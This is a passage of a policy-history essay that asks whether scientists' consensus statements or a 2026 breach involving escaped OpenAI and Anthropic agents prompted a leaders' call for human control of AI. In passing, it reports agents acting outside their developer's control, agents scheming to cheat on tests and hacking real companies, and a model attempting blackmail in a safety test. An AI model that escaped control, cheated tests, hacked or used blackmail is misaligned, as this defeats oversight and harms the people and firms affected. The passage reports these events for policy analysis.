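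The letter had many signatories, but they did not all agree on whether a slowdown was needed or how strong the warning should be. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too mild. He argued that officials would close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether it would collapse, and that nobody would begin a warning about it by praising its potential to improve commuting.

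The letter was more than a reaction to the breach. It does not mention the breach, and Anthropic linked its support to its own research on recursive self-improvement, published in June. But the public heard about the breach and the letter at almost the same time, and politicians soon cited them together. On 4 August the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, cited the escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic models and the "serious warnings from the people building them" as reasons for mandatory rules.

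### What the dates show

When OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, the Singapore Consensus had been public for 14 months, the Shanghai statement for 12 and the Global Call for 10. No group of national leaders had adopted their main proposals, and the declaration that 90 governments had signed in New Delhi did not contain the word "safety". Two months after the admission, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for independent evaluation of frontier models and asked UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance. This contrast is the best evidence for the rival explanation, that incidents changed governments' positions, because if the scientists' texts had been enough by themselves, they should have had some such effect sooner.

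However, some governments acted too early for the breach to explain their positions. President Xi spoke about preventing loss of control on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement and four days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. His officials had probably written the speech before either announcement. Scientists are a more plausible influence in China, where Zheng Nanning had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing in June. The order dealt only with hacking, and models had become much better at hacking by then, so their improvement may have influenced the US government more than either the scientists or the breach did.

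Scientists had also warned of this kind of problem before the public knew about the breach. In New Delhi in February, Yoshua Bengio said the rapid rise of autonomous agents was a notable change since the previous year, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). On 1 July he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", Business Standard reported. The Rome Declaration, which includes a clause on being able to halt self-improving systems, was published the same day as Hugging Face's announcement, so the laureates cannot have been responding to OpenAI's admission.

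The breach moved governments in different directions. The day after the leaders' call, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would watch AI closely but was "going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua. President Macron wanted countries to be able to audit models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors". Both men knew about the same incidents. An incident can persuade a government that there is a problem, but its choice of remedy depends largely on what it already believed about regulation and its own companies.

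### Five demands in four texts

If the scientists' proposals influenced the leaders' call, the leaders' demands should resemble them. The table compares five demands in the scientists' three texts of 2025 with the leaders' call of September 2026. "Close" means that two texts describe the same specific tasks in similar terms, and "shared idea" means that their demands are of the same kind.

| Demand | Singapore Consensus | Shanghai statement | Global Call | Leaders' call | Result |
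|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before deployment | Research on how outsiders could inspect models | Governments to require evaluations before and after deployment | Not in the text | Companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Shared idea |
| Incident reporting | Something developers could share in their own interest | Not one of its three main demands | Not in the text | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Shared idea |
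| Thresholds or red lines | A topic for research on audits | Red lines that other countries can verify | Agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | States to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold | Thresholds shared, red lines absent |
| International body | Outside its scope | A body to coordinate standards and verification | Suggested by the organisers, not in the text | UN members to "explore creating" an institution for standards and verification | Close to Shanghai |
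| Research funding | Priorities without a budget | Investment in systems that are safe by design | Not in the text | Access to scientific capacity, but no money for safety research | Absent |

The international body is the best evidence for the scientists' influence. The Shanghai group and the leaders gave it the same two jobs, and no AI summit declaration had called for a body that did both. But the Shanghai group wanted the body to support red lines, and the leaders kept the body while leaving out the red lines.

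The lack of research money is harder to explain if the scientists were influential. Research funding was politically the easiest of the five demands to meet, since a government can pay for research without restraining any company. The research agenda was also the main product of the two Singapore meetings. Its second edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has separate sections on assessing the risk of loss of control and on responding to incidents. The contributors met in May, two months before the public learned of the breach, so a government looking for research to fund afterwards would have found a recent list.

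### Why similar demands prove little

The leaders could have found several of these demands elsewhere. In 2024, ministers at the Seoul summit had planned to identify the levels at which risks would become severe. California already required large developers to report serious incidents. In June, G7 leaders had discussed sharing incident reports with company executives, as Tanner and colleagues describe. The leaders of Canada and Germany, both G7 members, signed the September call. Policy researchers had been proposing safety standards and reporting duties for frontier models since at least 2023.

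The EU's AI Act may be the simplest source. Its rules on evaluations and incident reports cover eight of the 20 countries whose leaders first signed the call, and the Commission, whose president also signed, enforces them. Norway is outside the EU, but its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had said two years earlier that it was following the EU's work closely in order to introduce the same legislation (*Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, 2024). Officials in Oslo and Helsinki who wanted to ask for evaluations and incident reports could have started from the Act.

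A demand as common as testing is weak evidence that the leaders' text drew on the Shanghai statement. Suppose officials who had the statement in front of them had a 95% chance of asking for testing, and officials who had never heard of it had a 90% chance. Finding the demand in the leaders' text would then multiply the odds that its drafters used the statement by 95/90, or about 1.06. A distinctive phrase is much better evidence. If drafters with a text at hand had a one-in-ten chance of repeating one of its sentences, and other drafters had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing the same sentence, finding it would multiply the odds by 100.

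The leaders' call contains a distinctive phrase of this kind, but it matches one in the developers' letter. The employees had written that "to realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society at large" might have to slow things down for a while. The leaders wrote: "To realise AI's potential, industry, governments and society must act now." Both texts then mention addressing risks and the need to "strengthen oversight". Coincidence is possible, but it is more likely that the leaders' call drew on the letter, or that the two texts shared an adviser or an earlier source.

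Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He did not say which words, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included this sentence. If they did, OpenAI helped write part of a statement in which heads of government asked for more control over companies like it.

The developers thought that society "may need" an option, whereas the leaders wanted action at once. The leaders' text also leaves out the letter's main request, as it does not mention automated research or tools for slowing it down. The shared sentence suggests that the leaders' drafters knew the letter, but it does not show that the letter made the leaders decide to act.

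### People who carried ideas between venues

Scientists could also influence governments by talking to them, which would not show in the wording of official texts. Bengio helped plan the Singapore meeting, signed the Shanghai statement, supported the Global Call and became co-chair of the UN panel. Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the UN in September 2025. On 1 July 2026, she and Bengio presented the panel's first report at a press conference that Guterres opened, according to a UN transcript. Xue Lan worked on the Singapore Consensus, signed both the Shanghai statement and the Global Call, and helps lead the association that represents China in talks on AI safety.

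Their careers show that the ideas could reach officials, but not that officials used them. Officials' views may instead have shaped the scientists' careers. The UN chose the members of its panel, and people may have wanted Bengio on it because they already took frontier risk seriously.

Singapore's government has had the closest contact with the scientists. It hosted both Consensus meetings, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke at the AI Safety Connect event in New York in September 2025, where Bengio and the red-lines campaigners presented their case. She also joined a panel on the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi the following February, after Bengio introduced it. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed the leaders' call. But Singapore was already interested in safety when it offered to host the meetings, so this contact is weak evidence that scientists changed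 its position.

Communications of the ACM names six governments whose ministers or officials spoke at the New York event: Brazil, Canada, Finland, India, Singapore and South Korea. The leaders of Canada, Finland and Singapore were among the first signatories a year later. That is half of the six, compared with about a tenth of all UN members. The comparison is rough, because six is a very small sample and governments that send speakers to such an event already differ from the rest. Norway, which led the call with Finland, does not appear in the magazine's account.

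Another source for Støre's position was Stuart Russell. At a seminar in Oslo in September 2024, with Russell in the audience, Støre quoted Russell's question: "How do you maintain power over entities more powerful than you?" He said that even a small country should tell the larger powers to cooperate on AI, and that he would take this message to China later that week. The prime minister had therefore held one of the central ideas of the 2026 call for two years when he led it. The speech supports the view that scientists influenced governments, but he gave it before the Paris summit, so it isn't evidence that the venues scientists turned to afterwards had any effect.

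The overlap between scientists and developers also complicates the rival explanation. Jakub Pachocki and Wojciech Zaremba signed both the Global Call and "Pacing the Frontier", and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed both the Shanghai statement and the developers' letter. Axios observed that a cause once led by academics, AI sceptics and local opponents of data centres now had support from company co-founders and chief scientists. If some of these developers got their views on international limits from the earlier campaigns, the scientists influenced governments through the companies.

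### What officials said had persuaded them

In their call, the leaders mentioned the recent incidents before the warnings from scientists and executives. They welcomed "recently launched initiatives" without naming any, and the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland cites none of the scientists' three documents. The President's Finnish-language announcement of the call, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), adds that the heads of the largest American AI companies had warned in recent weeks about where their own firms were heading.

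Five days before the call, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that the government would have intervened if the heads of three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products. He found it thought-provoking that the heads of the three largest American AI companies were now warning about developments in their own businesses, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). Because of this, he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response. This is the most direct statement of cause from anyone who led the call, and it suggests that the developers' warnings prompted him to act.

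Company leaders may persuade politicians more easily than campaigners do because supporting slower development can cost their companies sales, which makes their concerns seem less likely to be exaggerated. But thezvi notes that opponents dismissed the developers' letter as motivated by profit. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and a company that is ahead might welcome a slowdown that keeps its rivals behind.

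Politicians' own explanations need similar caution, because they tend to give the reasons that voters will recognise. Executives' warnings had been in the Norwegian news for weeks, while few voters had heard of the Singapore Consensus. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, suspected that politicians needed to show they were acting even though they knew they had no power over American companies (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). He called the text a promise to make rules, not the rules themselves. On this view, the leaders were responding to public alarm, and a list of respectable demands was useful whatever its source.

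When an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal could change, he said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the most advanced research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*).

American state legislators also cited the incidents, although some had acted before the incidents happened. On 3 September the sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI said that recent reports should serve as "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They mentioned agents that had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. California's law had been in force since January, so those events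 cannot have caused it. Officials sometimes cite the latest incident to support a position they took earlier, so their statements after the summer don't reliably show when they changed their minds.

### Proposals ready when the breach came

A combination of the two explanations fits more of the evidence than either does alone. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a period when an event makes governments look for a response. Governments rarely have time to invent a policy in that period, so people who have already prepared one have an advantage. On this account, the breach and the developers' warnings explain why the leaders acted in September 2026, and earlier proposals explain part of what they asked for.

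The leaders' demand for testing before deployment supports this account, because the breach that prompted it happened before any deployment. If they had reasoned only from the breach, they would probably have asked first for more secure testing and for rules on what companies do with unreleased models. Instead, they asked for a measure that scientists, ministers and European legislators had all supported for years. This suggests that the drafters took an existing proposal, but it does not indicate whose proposal it was.

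Scientists may also have influenced how leaders understood the breach. Kapoor and Narayanan saw it mainly as a failure of ordinary security, which would call for better security and legal liability. The leaders instead titled their statement a call for "control" and declared that AI must remain under human direction. Russell and Bengio had described the danger this way for years, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had warned in 2025 that control would become increasingly difficult. The UN panel's brief on the incident described it the same way, but it came out on the day of the leaders' call, so they cannot have relied on the published version. The developers' letter also referred to control, so even this influence may have reached the leaders through the companies.

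The combined account is hard to disprove, which is a weakness. So many people have made proposals about AI that almost any demand the leaders chose would have had an earlier author. The account becomes useful only if evidence can separate the scientists' contribution from everyone else's. Some kinds of evidence could do this:

- **Dated drafts from Oslo and Helsinki:** a draft from before 21 July would show that the call did not begin with OpenAI's admission. Passages from the Shanghai statement in an early draft, or comments from its signatories, would be strong evidence for the scientists.
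- **Records of who advised the two governments:** these could also explain how a sentence so like one in the developers' letter came to be in the final text.
- **A comparison of governments:** all of them learned of the same breach. If those in long contact with the scientists made more specific demands than others with similar laws and similar earlier views, the contact probably mattered.
- **A comparison of incidents:** in May 2025 Anthropic reported that a model had tried blackmail in a safety test, and no comparable appeal from national leaders followed. More cases could show whether leaders respond to the behaviour itself, to harm outside the laboratory or to warnings from executives.

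On the evidence available by December 2026, the breach and the developers' warnings explain the timing of the leaders' call better than the scientists' texts do. The scientists can reasonably claim some influence on the proposed institution and the wording on human control, but by then no official had publicly credited the Singapore, Shanghai or Global Call texts with influencing either.

Neither explanation easily accounts for why the leaders left out red lines. The campaigners had spent a year asking for these prohibitions, and the breach then supported their case with a real example of agents acting outside their developer's control. But a ban would have required the leaders to decide what American and Chinese companies must never build, and neither the campaign nor the breach had given them any power to enforce such a decision.
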